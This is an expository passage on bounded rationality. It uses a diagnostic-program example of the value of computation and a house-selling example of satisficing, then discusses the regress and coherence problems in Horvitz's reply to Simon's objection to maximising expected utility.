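For the first sore-throat patient, treatment gains 8 units if the disease is present and loses 2 if not. A quick approximation puts the probability of disease at 0.3, so treating now is worth 1 unit. Suppose that, by the program's estimate, an exact calculation is equally likely to give 0.1 or 0.5. At 0.1, the doctor should withhold treatment, which is worth 0. At 0.5, treatment is worth 3. The calculation would therefore raise the expected value from 1 to 1.5. If each minute of delay reduces the value by 0.1, the program should run a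 three-minute calculation but not a ten-minute one.

Satisficing can maximise expected utility. Suppose the seller of a house receives offers spread evenly between 0 and 100, and waiting for each new offer costs 2. If the best offer so far is r, one more offer will improve on it by (100 − r)² / 200 on average. This average gain equals the cost of waiting when r = 80, so the seller should accept the first offer of at least 80. But to work out that threshold, the seller must know how offers are distributed, and Simon thought people usually lack that kind of knowledge.

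Horvitz's reply has two further difficulties. First, deciding whether to calculate also takes calculation, and so does deciding whether to make that decision. In practice, designers stop the regress with a rule that takes little computation or a policy worked out in advance. Second, and more basically, under the laws of probability someone who knows a network's tables should already be certain of every answer that follows from them. A program that treats 0.1 and 0.5 as equally likely answers is uncertain about arithmetic, so it is not coherent in the sense the axioms require.

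Simon's objection therefore counts against maximising expected utility as a procedure, because nobody can carry it out completely. We can still use the rule as a standard for comparing shortcuts if we count the computation each one needs as a loss of utility. The network and utility function need only be detailed enough that further work on them would probably not improve the decision enough to justify the effort.
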